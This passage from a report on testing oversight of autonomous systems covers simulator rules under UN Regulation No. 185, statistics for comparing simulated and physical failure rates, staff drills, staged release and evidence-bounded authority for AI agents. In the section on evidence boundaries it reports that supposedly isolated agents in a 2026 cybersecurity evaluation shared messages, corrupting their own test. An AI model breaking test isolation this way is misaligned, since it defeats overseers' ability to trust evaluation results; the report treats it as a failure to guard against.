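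The manufacturer also has to justify its simulator. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft required manufacturers to document what the simulator is suitable for, what it assumes and where its errors come from, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and stands to gain from such a rule, but Sidley's account of the draft is similar. It adds that authorities will judge whether a test environment suits the claim, and may demand audits or further tests.

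According to London, the draft required quality in proportion to the risk, not a particular level of fidelity. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks. Assessors therefore have a lot to decide for themselves, and the guidance meant to make their decisions more consistent is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date.

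A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, may help. It is the first international scheme for qualifying a virtual test environment, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from November 2026. It covers the environment's performance, development and use. For the delivery robot, an assessor might ask whether simulated police tape looks like real tape to the robot's camera, whether the engineers checked their models after each change, and whether the simulator suits the company's purpose. The standard can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

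Both UN texts apply only to road vehicles, so they don't cover pavement robots, military drones or AI agents. The ISO standard also focuses on automated driving, but its principles are meant to work for ships and aircraft too.

### Do the rules cover the people?

The rules cover remote staff in much less detail. The text of Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times, according to an April 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. It defines only one of these functions, remote termination, which disables automated driving from a distance until someone lifts the order.

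In October, the United Kingdom proposed separating remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It wanted to agree on definitions first and perhaps add requirements later. One possible requirement would cover how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group first listed remote assistance among the topics the original texts did not address. A later list, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, puts it among existing provisions that need amendment. Proposals from this second phase are due by January 2029. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance.

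A manufacturer may therefore have to validate its simulated camera in detail and its simulated assistant hardly at all. London lists the physics of light and weather, the objects in a scene, and the sensors as what rFpro documents. Neither that list nor the Highways News account of the ISO standard mentions models of people, though an assessor could perhaps use the "usage" level to object if a company relied on a simulator built for braking to support a claim about supervisors.

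The UN rules also cover the organisation by requiring auditors to examine the manufacturer's safety management. An auditor could ask how many assistants are on duty at night. That would check whether the company has a sensible process, but the simulated assistant's five-second answers could still be wrong.

Manufacturers will also have to report critical events after release. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain as examples, but not unanswered requests for help.

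### Measuring the same outcome twice

The most direct way to check a simulated result is to measure the same outcome in the real world. Oktenli proposes to do this for the rover whose controller reduces its authority as its sensors become less trustworthy. The comparison is

R = physical unsafe rate / simulated unsafe rate

Oktenli's proposal includes 75 physical runs, 15 in each of five scenarios, such as a covered sensor or a disrupted connection. The simulated rate is 3.4 per cent. Oktenli would accept a ratio of up to 3 and treat anything higher as a sign that the simulation needs fundamental revision.

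Setting the limit in advance is good practice because nobody can move it after seeing the result. But 75 runs are too few to apply it. Suppose we count each run as safe or unsafe. A true ratio of 3 would mean a physical rate of 10.2 per cent, or about eight unsafe runs in 75. By chance, the count of unsafe runs would usually fall between 3 and 13, which gives a measured ratio anywhere from 1.2 to 5.1.

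| True ratio | Unsafe runs expected in 75 | Chance that the measured ratio is 3 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | over 99% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 86% |
| 3 | 7.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 10.2 | 18% |
| 6 | 15.3 | under 1% |

A simulation that understated the danger by a factor of four would pass almost one time in five. Oktenli's own calculation gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true unsafe rate above 20 per cent, about six times the simulated rate.

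Oktenli also plans to look for causes whenever the ratio exceeds 1.5. This is useful, but four unsafe runs are enough to trigger the search, and a perfectly accurate simulation would produce at least four about a quarter of the time.

The number of runs needed depends on how good the simulation is. Suppose the experiment must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a simulation whose true ratio is 3, and an 80 per cent chance of passing a better one. It would need about 90 runs if the better simulation's true ratio is 1, and about 440 if it is 2. Measuring a ratio near 3 to within half a point either way would take about 1,200 runs. At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours, which would be tedious but affordable with a rover made from $484 of parts. Repeated runs of the same scenario give less information than independent runs, so the real numbers would be higher.

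Even with more runs, the physical test has to count actions, because the simulated 3.4 per cent is a share of actions and one run contains many. The simulation also covered seven scenarios and the physical test covers five, which could change the ratio even if the simulator were perfect.

A good overall ratio can also hide errors that cancel out. In the model-car tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the ratio would have been 1.4, well below 3, even though the software-only simulation missed every real failure. Comparing the results scenario by scenario exposes such errors.

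Oktenli's project page, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, reports no physical results. According to the page, parts are still being bought, although the proposal to DARPA calls the rover operational, and neither document is dated. The plan is to run each of seven experiments at least 30 times. Those 210 runs would narrow the likely range to roughly 1.8 to 4.2 if the true ratio is 3.

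### Scenarios the developers haven't seen

A team that develops its simulator and its robot together will adapt each to the other over time. Testing on scenarios that outsiders write and keep secret can show how much of a good score comes from this adaptation.

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 98 per cent of its developers' own scenarios and 90 per cent of 200 secret ones written by outsiders. The gap might show that the developers tuned the robot to their own list, or only that the outsiders wrote harder scenarios. To separate the two explanations, the outsiders could write 400 scenarios, give the developers 200 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. Once the developers have finished their work, the two halves differ only by chance and in whether the developers have seen them.

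Hiring good outside writers to create a secret set of test scenarios costs money. Once the developers learn which scenarios the robot failed, they will fix those failures, and the set will no longer be a secret test. Someone also has to estimate how often each scenario occurs in real use, because the score can't be converted into a failure rate without those estimates.

The new UN rules provide for confirmatory tests, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's evidence, but it is unclear how much the manufacturer will know about the tests in advance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal under which the assessor may choose scenarios based on the manufacturer's description of its system and its safety claims. Such scenarios could miss the same situations the manufacturer missed. *ADS* also reports a proposal by SAE, an engineering society, that assessors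 could point out missing situations and ask the manufacturer for evidence about them. That would improve coverage, but the manufacturer would know each new scenario before the test.

A free-play red team costs more than scripted scenarios, but it can try attacks that no list of scenarios includes, provided that the organisers keep the first result and allow the red team to win.

### Drills and load tests with the real staff

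A company can test its own supervisors without telling them when. It can occasionally insert a recorded scene of a police cordon into a supervisor's ordinary queue, where it looks like a live request. The company can then measure whether she notices it, how long she takes and what she decides, at her usual desk and with her usual workload.

If 20 supervisors each did one drill a month, the company would have 240 results after a year, about enough to estimate the success rate reasonably precisely. A simulated supervisor based on these results would be much better than one with an invented delay.

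Drills can also cause problems. A supervisor dealing with a recorded cordon may keep a real robot waiting, so the software should withdraw the drill when a real request comes in. Staff should know that the company runs drills, since secret tests could damage their trust. But if the recordings are easy to recognise, supervisors will perform at their best only during drills. The company would need fresh, realistic recordings, and should ask supervisors afterwards whether they had recognised the drill.

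A similar drill can test a hotline for emergency services. Someone phones at random times and records how long it takes to reach a person who can move a vehicle. This costs almost nothing, but calls on quiet days would not have predicted how long San Francisco's dispatchers waited during the blackout.

Predicting how human oversight performs under heavy demand takes a load test, in which many vehicles ask for help at once. A simple simulation can show how the queue of requests grows. A live test also shows how staff respond, since they may work faster under pressure or start approving requests without reviewing them.

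The robots can stand in a depot during the test so that they don't block streets. The test mainly requires staff time, plus a plan for handling real requests that arrive while it runs. The company should test the whole fleet it plans to run, because a desk that can handle 50 robots may fail with 200. The test should also include events likely to cause a surge in requests, such as a power cut.

### Running silently, then in stages

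In silent running, or shadow mode, a person controls the machine while the software receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. Suppose people steer the delivery robots by remote control for 10,000 trips and come across 12 police cordons. If the software would have asked for permission at nine, it detected 75 per cent of them. With only 12 cases, the true rate could be from about 43 to 95 per cent, but the cordons are real and occur as often as they do in ordinary use.

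Silent running is safe because the software controls nothing, but for the same reason it can't show what would have happened if the software's decisions had been carried out. If the software would have turned left where the person turned right, the recording shows only what followed the right turn. Silent running also can't test whether a supervisor answers the software's requests or whether a command takes effect. The company has to pay people to do the work that the software is supposed to take over, and someone has to judge each disagreement, since the person is sometimes wrong.

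Staged release tests the whole chain with a few machines first. The company might start with ten robots on a few streets and add more only if the results meet a standard set in advance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends a similar principle for AI agents in general, which is to expand what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, failures are detected, recovery is safe and human control is suitable. The paper presents this as a guide for judgement, not a law established by data.

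A stage needs a stopping rule, or a company under commercial pressure may explain away each bad result. Suppose the rule is to stop the release if robots enter a closed area without permission twice in their first 100 encounters with cordons. If the true rate of such entries is 5 per cent, the rule will stop the release about 96 per cent of the time; if it is 1 per cent, about 26 per cent of the time. A company that finds 1 per cent acceptable might consider that too many false alarms and raise the threshold, but the rule would then catch the worse system less often.

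The public bears some of the risk of staged release, because failures happen on real streets. Small fleets also can't reveal problems that appear only in large ones, such as Waymo's queue during the blackout, so the company needs a load test at each new fleet size.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated tests are much more plentiful than real ones, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose the company has a large collection of cordon scenarios. It simulates 10,000, chosen at random, and the robot's oversight fails in 4 per cent. It then stages 200 others, also chosen at random, with a real robot, real tape and its own supervisors. It also simulates each of these 200 with the same layout, light and traffic. Oversight fails in 10 per cent of the staged tests and 5 per cent of the matching simulations.

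The twins failed slightly more often than the 10,000 other simulated runs, which suggests that the 200 staged cordons happened to be harder than average. The company can correct for this with

corrected failure rate = r + λ(S − s)

where r is the failure rate in the real tests (10 per cent), s the rate among their twins (5 per cent) and S the rate in the large simulation (4 per cent). The weight λ determines how far to trust the simulator. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 10 + (4 − 5) = 9 per cent. Statisticians call this technique a control variate.

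The gain depends on whether the twins fail at the same cordons as the real robot. If every failed twin matches a real failure, the margin of error falls from 4.2 percentage points with the 200 real tests alone to about 3, roughly what 350 real tests would give. If none matches, using λ = 1 widens the margin to 5.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator. The company can estimate the best λ from the pairs, which gives about 0.95 in the first case and close to zero in the second.

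The method also gives a developer a reason to improve the simulator, because fewer real tests are needed when the twins match reality more closely. With a simulator like the one in the model-car study, the developer would gain almost nothing.

The correction can't help with failures too rare to occur in 200 real tests, and it applies only to the kinds of cordon in the collection. Staged cordons also differ from those met in ordinary operation, because a supervisor who knows that the company is staging them this week will be watching for them. Zhu and Cai include rare hazards and repeated unattended operation among the typical blind spots of controlled physical experiments.

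### Evidence with a boundary

A test is run on a proxy for the real system, so someone has to argue that the result carries over. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh et al., June 2026) sets out what that argument must contain. It defines a sandbox as any bounded, instrumented test environment, such as a simulator, a laboratory rig or a supervised trial. A sandbox result cannot prove a claim about deployment, and it supports one only if it passes through what the paper calls an assumption gate, whose six parts are fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance.

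Singh and colleagues identify two recurring failures. In one, somebody skips the gate and treats a bounded result as a guarantee about deployment. In the other, an attack corrupts the test environment or its records. In OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly isolated agents shared messages, which shows how a system can undermine its own test.

Singh and colleagues judge each part of the evidence in relation to a particular claim, and combine the parts by a weakest-link rule, so a claim is only as well supported as its weakest part. A simulator with excellent physics and an invented supervisor therefore gives weak support to a claim about oversight, however good its average score, but it might give strong support to a claim about braking.

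The rule sensibly prevents averaging from hiding a serious gap. But it rates only how well a claim is supported, and how often oversight works is still the product of each link's reliability in the oversight chain.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) gives a good example of stating such a boundary. It proposes that an AI agent's authority should shrink or grow with the evidence that currently supports it, and it distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to present conditions. Tests of a trading agent in a calm market remain valid during a crash but no longer apply. The agent might then have to trade smaller amounts, ask a human before each trade, or only make recommendations.

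Each change to the agent's authority gets a new version number. Suppose the agent places an order under version 41, and new evidence reduces its trading limit while the order is in the queue. The current version becomes 42, so the order fails a check just before it reaches the market. The agent would have to get permission again under the new limit.

Shajari tested the method with scripted scenarios, a trading profile and a simulated broker. The paper describes the result as evidence about one implementation in one domain, "not a cross-domain guarantee of harmful-behavior prevention". The result also does not show that the method prevents social or ethical harm. Writing a requirement into the system's rules does not guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. Protection against outdated orders also depends on how the final checkpoint commits a trade.

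From these statements, a reader who wants to use the system in a hospital can see at once that the tests don't cover hospital use. The statements don't make the evidence stronger, and another author could write a similar list for a badly designed test.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence would also be useful for physical systems. If the delivery company has tested its oversight only in daylight, the robot could lose its authority to approach cordons after dark until the company tests its oversight in the dark too. The limits of the test would then restrict what the robot may do, even if the operators never read the test report.

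### How to word the claim

"The oversight works 97 per cent of the time" gives a reader no way to tell what the company tested. A better sentence would state the scenarios, the adversary, the human model and the sample. For the delivery robot, using the invented figures from the examples above, it could be:

> "The robot stayed out of the closed area an estimated 91 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval: 88 to 94) at police cordons like those in a collection that outsiders wrote and withheld from our developers. This estimate assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the robot or its supervisor and that requests do not surge. It is based on 10,000 simulated cordons with a supervisor modelled on 240 unannounced staff drills, and we corrected it using 200 staged cordons with our own supervisors."
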